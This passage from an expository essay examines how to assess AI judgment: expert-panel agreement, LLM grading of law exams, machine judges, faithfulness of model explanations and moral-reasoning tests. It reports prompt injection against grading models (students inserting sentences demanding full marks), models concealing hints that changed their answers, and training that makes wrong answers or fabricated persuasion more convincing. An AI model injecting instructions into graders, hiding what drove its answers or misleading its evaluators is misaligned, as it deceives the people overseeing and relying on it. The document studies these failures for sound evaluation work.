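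This limit applies to someone who behaves like another member of the panel. A system that always gave the answer most specialists favour would do better, because it would never take the minority side. If 60% of specialists favour that answer (p = 0.6), the system would match the majority of a new five-member panel about 68% of the time, and a larger panel more often. A computer can therefore outscore individual specialists on disputed cases by predicting the popular answer, without being a better doctor.

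Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had independently checked each X-ray for nine findings. The researchers scored three other radiologists and four AI systems against the majority of the five. On average, the three radiologists matched the majority 63% of the time when the five had split three to two, and 95% of the time when the five were unanimous. Both figures are close to what the model predicts.

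The results for one finding, whether the X-ray showed a support device in the patient's body, make clear what an overall score can hide.

| Agreement among the five | X-rays | Other radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% |

On the most disputed X-rays, Gemini 3 looks nearly as good as the radiologists. On the undisputed ones it is 26 points behind, so a test made up mostly of disputed cases would have concealed a large weakness. (Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3, so the pattern is more useful than the score.)

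Another of the paper's examples, enlarged hearts, is less convincing. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are really positive) with recall (the share of positive cases flagged). Gemini 3 scored 0.66 overall against the radiologists' 0.68, but 0.35 against their 0.70 on the unanimous cases. Only about six of the 162 unanimous cases showed an enlarged heart, so a few X-rays could have produced Gemini 3's drop. In accuracy, Gemini 3 was 7 points behind the radiologists on the unanimous cases and 6 points behind overall.

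As a remedy, the researchers recommend scoring cases separately by level of agreement, and reporting how many cases each level contains and how many opinions each case received. For yes-or-no tasks, they advise against drawing conclusions from the overall score alone if it is below 80%. An assessor can treat the high-agreement cases almost as if they had a clear standard, and a system that often fails them has a serious problem. A mismatch with a three-to-two majority is much weaker evidence of a mistake.

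None of this is possible with only one opinion per case, because the assessor would see no disagreement even where experts would have disagreed.

### GPT-5 as a law professor

In Moor's grading example, nobody could count how many of a professor's grades were correct, but we can still compare a computer's grades with the professor's. Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Grading Machines*, using exams that professors at leading US law schools had already graded. The exams were from courses in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*

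*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading open-ended legal answers, reports how closely GPT-5's grades matched professors' grades on 205 student scripts from four exams. The correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 across the exams without a rubric, and from 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric.

To judge whether that is good, we need to know how consistently professors grade. One professor graded the answers to one question twice, and the two sets of grades were closer to each other than to GPT-5's. The difference was not statistically significant, but one question is too little evidence to show that GPT-5 is as consistent as the professor. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the paper's authors, said in Artificial Lawyer's *AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors* (2025) that "we don't yet know whether AIs are as reliable as humans".

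Agreement with one's own earlier grades is also a demanding comparison, because different professors agree less. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was only 0.58, but the reliability of the average of all 17 was 0.96. The Spearman-Brown formula links the two figures. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability:

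kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this formula, three such professors would reach about 0.81, so even a small panel is much more reliable than one grader. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that the graders share. Nagl cites evidence that longer answers and legible handwriting get higher grades. If seventeen professors all preferred neat handwriting, their grades would agree closely and still be biased.

Correlation also fails to show when one grader is always more generous by the same amount. Suppose a professor gives five scripts 58, 63, 69, 74 and 86 points, and a computer gives each three points more. The correlation is a perfect 1, but if the pass mark is 65, the professor fails two students and the computer fails only one. The difference is harmless if the school only ranks students on a curve, but with a pass mark it decides whether the student with 63 passes. An assessor should also report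 the average difference between the graders and how often they agree on who passes.

Errors can be sizeable even when the correlation is high and the grades have been corrected for severity. If the professor's grades have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best prediction of them from the computer's grades will typically be off by about 4 points at a correlation of 0.93, and by about 6 at 0.78.

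Eric Posner, another of the paper's authors, doubts that the professor's grade is the right target. "There isn't an objective grade," he told the law school, suggesting that each exam has a range of reasonable grades. If so, some of the differences between GPT-5's grades and the professors' are not errors by either.

### Splitting a fuzzy task

The rubric improved GPT-5's agreement with the professors, and rubrics also help human graders agree with each other. In a German mock exam that Nagl describes, graders' marks for the same script were spread over 5.25 points without a scoring scheme and 2.94 points with one. A rubric can improve agreement by separating the parts of a task that have a clear answer from those that need judgment.

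Take an invented exam question about whether an exchange of emails formed a contract and, if it did, what the buyer can recover.

| What the answer should do | Points | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the second email changed the price | 3 | Yes or no |
| State the rule on acceptance correctly | 3 | Yes or no |
| Apply the rule to the wording of the emails | 4 | Yes or no for each email |
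| Calculate damages consistently with its own conclusion | 4 | Yes or no |
| Weigh the best argument on the other side | 6 | Panel |

Any trained grader can score the first 14 points, and the assessor can check those scores with kappa as before. The panel then has to score only the last six. The same approach would have worked for MYCIN. A grader could have checked questions with clear answers, such as whether a patient was allergic to a drug, and left the panel to judge whether two drugs were better than penicillin alone.

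The rubric should credit the reasoning as well as the conclusion, because two students can defend opposite conclusions equally well. Under German examination law, examiners may not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong or penalize the same mistake twice. A student who wrongly concludes that a contract exists but then calculates the damages correctly should lose points only for the first step.

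A defensible answer can still be hard to score. If a student argues well that there was no contract, the question of damages, worth 4 of the 20 marks, never arises. Scoring the answer out of 20 penalizes the student for a legitimate choice, but scoring it out of 16 could give full marks for less work. Nagl recommends that the examiner settle such cases with a rule, and decide in advance which errors are bad enough to fail an answer whatever its total. If the examiner finds a defect in the rubric during grading, they should correct it and regrade every script it affects.

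Dividing the task into smaller parts does not always help. Yes-or-no criteria produce more agreement partly because they discard information. Posner points out that a detailed rubric also leaves less room for judgment when a student gives a creative answer. It's sensible to reserve a few points for unexpected merit, as long as the grader has to write down the reason for awarding them.

### Sixteen law professors choose between answers

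Experts can also compare two answers and pick the better one instead of scoring each. In one experiment that Nagl reviews, practising lawyers judged answers that researchers had produced at three levels of quality. The lawyers' rankings closely matched the intended order when they compared pairs (a correlation of 0.91), but barely matched it when they scored with a rubric (0.15). Real answers seldom differ so neatly, since one may be better on the law and worse on the facts, so the experiment probably overstates the advantage of comparing pairs.

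*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) used paired comparison on questions that first-year students might ask about contract law. The researchers invited all 60 professors who had recently taught from a particular casebook, and 16 took part. The professors proposed questions, the researchers chose 40 of them, and each professor answered ten that they had not written. Two Google AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The researchers asked the systems for answers about as long as the professors' and standardized the formatting.

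The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, each time choosing the answer they would rather give to a student. They never judged their own answers, and they could not declare a tie. In comparisons between a human answer and an AI answer, they chose the AI answer about 75% of the time. Every professor preferred the AI answers overall, and the most sceptical chose them 56% of the time. Individual professors' answers won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with AI answers, so the best professor was about level with the AI systems.

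As with MYCIN, there is less evidence than the number of judgments suggests. The 2,918 comparisons involved 40 questions and 16 judges, and some compared the two AI systems with each other. The professors also came disproportionately from the most prestigious law schools. But the preference was too large and widespread to be plausibly explained by chance.

The professors' reasons for preferring the AI answers are harder to determine. Longer answers tended to win, but the AI answers won more often than their length and other surface features predicted. Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors shared a professional standard, since they agreed with one another more often than their general preference for AI required. But the benchmark for this comparison is the lowest rate of agreement that the win rates allow, which is easy to exceed. Two professors who independently chose Gemini's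 answer 76% of the time would agree in about 64% of cases. The actual rate was about 65% on hypothetical problems and legal doctrine, and about 77% on policy questions. The policy result is better evidence of a shared standard, which is surprising because those questions have the least definite answers.

A preference also doesn't show that an answer is correct or good. The professors chose between two answers without marking either for accuracy, so a fluent answer with a mistake in it could win, and one answer had to win even if both were bad. The professors could also flag answers that would harm a student's learning, which partly made up for this. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of the human ones, with a range from 1% to almost 40% for individual professors.

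The human baseline was also fairly weak, because the researchers asked the professors to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to do no research. Those limits are realistic for a quick question after class, but the comparison doesn't show how the AI systems measure up to a professor's careful work. Salinas and colleagues also say that they measured which answers professors prefer, not whether students learn more from them.

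### Letting a machine stand in for the panel

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model to apply the panel's standards to further cases. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) sets two tests for using a model this way. First, experts who apply the written standards independently must agree with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67. Second, the model must reproduce the experts' verdicts on cases that nobody used to develop it, with an F1 score above 0.70.

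Researchers tried this on AI answers to questions about the news. When two experts sorted the cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, they agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.83, and the machine judge's F1 score was 0.81. On whether an answer was politically neutral, the experts' alpha was 0.72 and the machine judge's F1 score was 0.86. The experts' standards seem to have helped the machine judge a lot. At spotting bad sources, it agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.79, while two judges that AI agents had built without those standards scored 0.30 and 0.03. The machine judge was much worse at telling which answers were well sourced overall, where its correlation with the experts was 0.37.

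A machine can match a panel's final labels even when the experts disagreed with one another. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had experts decide whether individual claims in AI answers were supported by evidence. Agreement among the experts was low (alpha = 0.39), often because they differed over how strictly to read words like "most". A senior expert settled the disagreements, and the machine judge scored 0.75 against the resulting labels. But as Elangovan and colleagues point out, an adjudicator's verdict is one more expert opinion, and a different adjudicator might have produced different labels.

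The score of 0.75 is also less impressive than it looks. It is an average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, weighted by how common each kind is, and about 80% of the test claims were supported. A judge that called every claim supported would score about 0.71 and pass without checking anything. If both kinds of claim count equally, that judge scores 0.44 and the real one scores 0.69, which is clearly better but just short of the threshold.

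Small errors by a machine judge can also add up. Wilde and colleagues failed any answer with even one claim the judge marked false, and answers from Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 17 claims. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that wrongly rejected 2% of true claims would fail about 29% of error-free answers of that length, and a smaller share of shorter ones.

When a machine judge and the experts disagree, the experts aren't always right. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the machine had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the machine was right or the claim was seriously ambiguous. It's worth reviewing a sample of the disagreements before counting them all against the machine.

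On a fuzzy standard, a model can agree well with the majority of a panel and still miss a minority reading. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam answers in which three examiners read an unclear grading rule in different ways. Of 26 language models, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, although it was defensible. An assessor who replaced the panel with any of these models would no longer see the dispute.

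Some machine judges fail much more obviously. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a test on the Polish exam for members of the public procurement appeals board. GPT-4o was given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, then graded three rulings written by language models. Nagl reports that it gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the official committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Newer models may well do better, but any machine judge should be tested on answers that are well written and badly wrong before anyone relies on it.

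A machine judge should also be tested on answers written to influence its grading. A student can add a sentence to an essay telling the machine to award full marks. In one set of experiments Nagl cites, such instructions succeeded in 56.9% of attempts on average against judges that used rubrics. An assessor can test for this by inserting the same kind of sentence into answers the judge has already graded and seeing whether the grades go up.

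## Testing the justifications a computer gives

The reasons a computer gives for a decision are evidence of its competence only if they are good reasons and are related to how it decides. A language model can write a fluent defence of almost any decision, so an assessor has to test both conditions.

### What a justification has to do

Suppose a charity uses a language model to decide on small grants. The model rejects a youth football club's application and gives the justification that the club already has enough money for its project. This justification must meet four conditions to be good evidence that the model decides such cases well.

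1. Its facts are true. The club really has the money.
2. They bear on the decision. The club's savings matter only if the charity means to help groups that can't pay for themselves.
3. They are enough to support it. If the club owes all the money to its landlord, having it in the bank is a poor reason to refuse.
4. They predict what the model decides in other cases. It should usually refuse similar clubs with similar savings, and it should reconsider if this club turns out to have none.

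An assessor can check whether a justification is true, relevant and sufficient by reading it alongside the case file. If it is, the decision is defensible, however the model produced the reasons. But to learn anything about the model's next decision, the assessor also has to know whether the model's stated reasons predict its decisions.

A computer's justification can sound reasonable and still fail to predict what it will decide in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve into the men. The principle can't have decided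 the first case, because it would have led the model to go straight on in both.

### MYCIN printed its own records

MYCIN could answer questions about its advice. Clancey's *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* describes how this worked for its choice of drugs. The program ranked the possible drugs for each microbe, then proposed combinations, starting with those that used the fewest and best drugs. It checked whether each combination covered all the likely microbes, whether two of the drugs did the same job, and whether the patient's allergies, age or pregnancy ruled anything out. MYCIN recommended the first combination that passed.

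At each step, MYCIN recorded which criterion had counted for or against a drug. When a doctor asked a question, another part of the program found the relevant records and printed them in order. When asked why it had prescribed chloramphenicol for *E. coli*, it printed these reasons: the drug was a treatment of choice for *E. coli* meningitis, the patient's microbe was sensitive to it, nothing ruled it out, and it belonged to the combination that covered everything with the fewest drugs. Doctors could also enter their own prescription, which MYCIN would check in the same way and compare with its own.

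These explanations were faithful because the program had recorded them while deciding. This required deliberate design. The programmers had patched an earlier version to handle special cases until its logic was too confusing to explain, so they started again with a cleaner structure.

A computer can explain its decision accurately and still have used a bad rule. MYCIN's criteria came from physicians, and its explanations went no further than statements such as "treatment of choice", but a doctor who disagreed could at least see which criterion to dispute.

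A language model keeps no such record. It generates its explanation in much the same way as its answer. Many models now write out a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, because a model's later words depend on its earlier ones, but it may leave out other things that affected the answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't look up the true basis of a language model's answer, so they supply a possible basis themselves and check whether the model reports it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

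Chen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Models whose training rewards led them to exploit hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Young used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

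| Hint | Answers it changed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

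The models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that had changed their answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% here, almost twice its rate in the earlier experiment. Young suggests that this is because his hints were more explicit, his judge accepted more as an acknowledgment, and the model may have changed in the meantime. When he judged the same transcripts by a second method, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. The experiments show that models often leave out something that influenced their answers, but they don't establish how often this happens in general.

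Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. A sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed 186 answers. If chance caused that many switches under every hint, the true rate for the earlier-conversation hint would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

Users may see even less than these figures suggest. In a rough count of keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. He interprets this as suppression, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an assessor who can see the chain of thought should read it as well as the answer.

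Models can also mention factors that had little effect on their decisions. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged an increased probability in 92% to 97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Counting mentions is therefore a poor way to tell what changed a model's decision. The explanations aren't necessarily unfaithful, though, because a model can give a factor some weight without changing its decision.

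### Changing the case

A hint is an artificial influence, and researchers know about it in advance. To study ordinary decisions, they can instead change a detail of the case and see whether the decision changes.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this method in *Would this change your answer?*. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B described code that picks a random number, and gave the range as 2 to 9 when it was actually 2 to 11. The researchers suspected that the model had relied on the labels "max" and "min" in the code instead of following the arithmetic. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 tries with the original labels, but in only 1 of 30 with the labels renamed "a" and "b".

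An investigation like this cost roughly one or two dollars, so an assessor could afford many. But Karvonen and colleagues treat only the outcomes of the edits as established. They say the written explanations their method produces are often compelling, but many are probably partly wrong or incomplete.

When a model says it rejected an option because a fact was missing, the assessor can test that explanation by supplying the fact. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with small models and questions about films and people. In one case, a model said it had ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence giving the year of death, but kept its original choice when the added sentence was irrelevant.

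The overall results were mixed. In one experiment with three models, when only one of the two additions moved the choice on a question, it was about 3.6 times as likely to be the named fact as the irrelevant sentence. Two further experiments, one with different models and one with more options, did not clearly confirm this. The strongest result concerned placement rather than content. An irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than when it was added to an option the model had not mentioned.

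Without the irrelevant sentences, some of that effect would have looked like evidence that the stated reason mattered. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar problem with experiments that disrupt a model's chain of thought. Disrupting only the format of the chain changed the model's behaviour, so the researchers had to compare real reasoning with neutral filler.

Mayne and colleagues asked a broader question: does reading a model's explanation help anyone predict its other decisions? They gave 18 models 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease. Other models saw the decision on the first case and predicted the decision on the second, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

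(A<sub>with</sub> − A<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − A<sub>without</sub>)

A is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise it from 70% to 79%, that is 9 of the 30 points available, or 30%. The actual percentages ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations gave some information about how it decided. But for 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors predicted the second decision incorrectly after reading them.

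Larger models do not reliably explain their decisions better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to name an edit that would change their own decision, and larger models were right more often. Mayne and colleagues also saw improvement with size among smaller models, but no clear trend among the leading commercial ones. Size probably helps up to a point, after which other factors matter more.

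### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often don't know why they do things. In one of their own experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers asked them directly.

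Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation give plausible-sounding reasons based on shared ideas about why anyone would make such a choice. Their evidence was that observers who only guessed at the causes of someone's behaviour often gave the same answers as the person, and were about as accurate.

Language models do slightly better on a comparable test. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predict its decisions more than explanations by other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. The two results come from very different tasks, so they don't show that models explain their own decisions more accurately than people do. But they make it hard to dismiss a computer's reasons just because it produced them after deciding, since people often do the same.

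A language model is also easier to test than a shopper, who can't forget the first choice and choose again with the stockings in a new order. An assessor can have the model decide the same case a hundred times with one detail changed.

### Convincing and wrong

Panels judge reasons by reading them, and training can make bad reasons more convincing. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a common training method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve of. Human judges had between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long text or a programming problem was correct. The training didn't make the models better at either task, but the share of wrong answers the judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions about texts and 18 for the programming problems.

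The models in that study are now old, but later work has found the same pressure. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that models rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs made much more use of misleading strategies, including fabrication. Guiding the models' strategies, starting from a better model and rewarding honest methods reduced this without making the models less persuasive.

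*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that models learn to sound sure because raters prefer fluent, confident answers to ones that admit uncertainty. Asking for better explanations can also make them less faithful. This happened with one way of prompting in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, even though the explanations were closer to people's.

An assessor needs to find out how often a panel accepts bad reasons before using the panel's satisfaction to measure the quality of a computer's reasons.

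### A test in five steps

In this invented example, the charity's model refuses the football club for two reasons. The club's savings of £18,000 are more than it spends in a year, which, according to the model's justification, is grounds for refusal under section 4 of the charity's guidelines. The club also has no child protection policy.

**The facts and citations need checking.** The accounts confirm the savings, and the application contains no child protection policy. But section 4 only says that the charity may take savings into account, so the model has overstated the rule. Even simple claims about the case file can be wrong. In a small pilot, Rastogi found that about 32% of the models' specific complaints were false, because the "missing" fact was in the text.

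**Change one stated reason.** The assessor edits the application and runs the model 20 times on each version.

| Version of the application | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| Savings cut to £3,000 | 5 |
| Child protection policy added | 17 |
| Irrelevant sentence of similar length added | 17 |
| Savings cut to £3,000 and policy added | 4 |
| Treasurer's foreign name replaced with an English one | 8 |

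The savings clearly matter, but adding a child protection policy makes no more difference than adding an irrelevant sentence. This could be because the savings alone are enough for a refusal. However, the policy makes almost no difference even when the savings are low, so the model probably gave a reason that had little to do with its decision.

An assessor can test a justification by changing a detail that should not matter to the decision. When the treasurer has an English name, refusals fall from 18 to 8. That drop is far too large to be chance, and the name never appeared in the justification. The assessor should repeat the test on many other applications before concluding that the model is biased.

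The assessor asks the model for the best case for the opposite decision, giving the club the grant, then shows both arguments to a panel without saying which one the model gave first. If the panel finds them equally good, the case may just be close, so the assessor should also try this on easy cases. If the model can argue just as convincingly for a plainly wrong decision, the quality of its arguments is little evidence that it decides well.

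An assessor can test a model's justifications by planting wrong decisions. The assessor takes 100 past applications to which the guidelines give a clear answer and has the model defend the wrong decision in 50 of them. One group of judges sees the case files, the decisions and the justifications, while a similar group sees only the case files and the decisions. If the judges without justifications catch 40 of the 50 wrong decisions and those with justifications catch only 25, the justifications are making the judges worse at spotting wrong decisions.

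The result also shows how much the judges' approval reduces the error rate. If the model is normally wrong in 10% of cases, and the judges who read its reasons catch half of its mistakes and wrongly reject 10% of its correct decisions, they will approve 50 wrong decisions and 810 right ones out of every 1,000. About 6% of the decisions they approve will still be wrong, which is a smaller improvement than the charity might expect from a careful review.

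### Moral decisions

Moral decisions are the hardest to test because people may disagree about which decision is right and which reasons are good. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). Their definition of competence is stricter than Moor's, but one of their reasons for it is practical, since competence in this sense helps predict how a model will behave.

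Joshua May and his colleagues describe three difficulties. The first is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. May told UAB Reporter (2026) that language models have in effect memorized the standard test questions and the commentary on them. He and his colleagues therefore want new questions that a model can't answer well just by predicting what people want to hear.

Moral decisions also depend on many considerations, and a model has to tell which ones matter. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. An assessor can change both kinds of detail and see whether only the relevant ones affect the decision. Changing the question's format also helps, since models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

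The third difficulty is that moral values vary between cultures and fields, and May and his colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this. A panel from one place will tend to reward reasons familiar there. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models' judgments matched people's on dilemmas where most people agreed, but where people disagreed, the models drew on a narrower set of values than people did.

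*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers that tested the moral abilities of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and none checked whether the model's reasons had led to its verdict.

Snoswell and colleagues argue that most hard moral questions have no single correct answer, so assessors should look for the kind of reasonableness that people expect of one another. A reasonable decision maker reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. They would also separately score whether the model notices the morally relevant facts, connects them with reasons and draws a sensible conclusion. People who disagree about the conclusion may then still agree that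 the model missed an important fact.

Early results from this approach were mixed. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on several such steps. The models generally beat non-experts on ready-made dilemmas, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by MINT, a research group that includes some of the same researchers. But several models did worse than people when the researchers mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones.

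Models may no longer have that weakness. Seth Lazar, who worked on the study, notes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that it used only twelve cases. In a later test with 1,000 cases, distracting material hardly changed which facts the models picked out. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) explains that such tests check whether a model's list of relevant facts stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter morally. Testers don't have to decide which list is correct, but a model that always overlooks the same fact would pass.

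Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, challenge another pessimistic result. In an earlier test called MoReBench, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each moral dilemma should cover, and leading models' analyses earned only about 60% to 75% of the marks. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write such lists themselves, the lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Many of the philosophers' points also broke the test's rule against being too specific, and rewriting them raised the models' average score from 71% to 89%.

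This shows that the original scores were too harsh, but it is weaker evidence that the models reason well. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so the test probably measures how many considerations a model can list rather than how well it weighs them. Language models also did the rewriting. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing points and organizing them into a sound argument are different tasks, and that their results don't show whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons.

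Lazar now considers coherence across cases the more important test, because language models can easily produce a justification for any side of a single case. His group wrote sets of seven statements in which one morally important feature steadily increased. An invented example of such a feature is the number of people a policy would save. Models chose between each statement and an unrelated alternative, 20 times per comparison. A coherent model should choose the statement more often as the number of people rises. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model that had not been further trained to be an assistant.

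Some of the remaining incoherence may be noise, since the measured rate for a true 50–50 choice typically varies by about 11 percentage points over 20 tries. The test also covers only stated preferences, which may not match how a model acts.

### Can anyone test a machine's evaluations?

In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), the philosopher Scott Robbins argues that people should not delegate evaluations to machines. Two of his arguments concern competence. He claims that nobody can test how effective a machine's evaluations are. He also claims that we judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and that current AI can't provide those considerations.

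The expert panels are evidence against the claim about effectiveness. MYCIN's blind panel rated a medical student far below the specialists, so its verdicts did measure something about skill. Robbins could reply that a panel's verdicts are also evaluations, and that agreeing with experts is not the same as being right. That is a good reply where experts are deeply divided, as the three psychiatrists were, but it applies equally to human evaluators. If nobody can measure how well a computer grades essays because there are no correct grades, the same is true of a professor.

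The argument about considerations therefore needs a relevant difference between machines and people. Robbins is asking for the considerations that actually led to a judgment, and the experiments with hints show that a language model's reasons often leave some of them out. A literal demand that machines give considerations would be too weak to exclude them, since MYCIN printed the ones it had used and language models now give reasons for almost anything, so a literal claim that machines can't give them is too strong. The experiments support giving a model's reasons little weight until someone has tested them, but they don't support a general ban, because the tests can succeed and people's accounts of their own reasons can be just as unreliable.

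Robbins also argues that machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires, and that they should not be in a position to change our values. Even perfect test results would not answer these objections, because they concern who should have the power to decide, not how well a computer would use it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics and some kinds of programming, a justification can settle whether an answer is correct. Someone can write a proof in a formal language using a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean. A small, heavily tested part of the program, called the kernel, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing it looks.

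A computer can sometimes fully check a justification that a panel of experts cannot. In 1998, the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on extensive computer calculation. After years of work, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales and his colleagues then wrote a version that a computer could check in full, finishing it in 2014.

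Faithfulness doesn't matter here, because a proof is just as good even if the language model found it by trial and error and then gave a misleading account of how it did so. The assessor also doesn't need to predict the model's other decisions, since each new answer can come with its own proof.

As with the proof about the braking program, the remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what people meant. Suppose a programmer asks for a proof that a program sorts lists, and the formal statement requires only that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this statement, and the proof could be flawless. The statement should also have required the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

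Even in a formal language, a statement that looks right may mean something slightly different from what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative.

The assessor therefore needs to check the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. People who understand the problem can read the statement independently and say what they think it means. The assessor can also test it on easy examples, including some that should fail. Testing the sorting statement on the program that always returns an empty list would have exposed the gap.

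The charity could use a proof too. If it wrote down exactly which groups are eligible, someone could prove that an ordinary program applying those rules never refuses an eligible group. But the charity would still have to decide whether a club with £18,000 in the bank should be eligible.

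## When reasons are required however good the record

Even if thorough testing shows that the charity's model is right about grants 99% of the time, the football club may want to know why the charity turned it down. The model's record would be good evidence that the refusal was correct, but it wouldn't show whether the charity had misread the club's accounts, or what the club should change before applying again.

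A good enough record can satisfy an assessor who wants reasons as evidence of competence, but no record can satisfy the club, which wants reasons because the decision affects it. People who argue about unexplained AI decisions often confuse these two demands, so one side defends a system's accuracy while the other complains about how it treats people.

### The case for relying on the record

Moor was willing to infer competence from performance alone. A system that has decided many varied cases well will probably decide a similar new case well too.

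In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can listen to their arguments, count the other experts on each side, compare credentials, look for conflicts of interest, or check past records. Goldman thought past records might be the best of these. A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or support the conclusion. He can notice that one expert always has an answer to the other's evidence, which is some sign of greater knowledge, but a well-coached speaker can seem just as knowledgeable.

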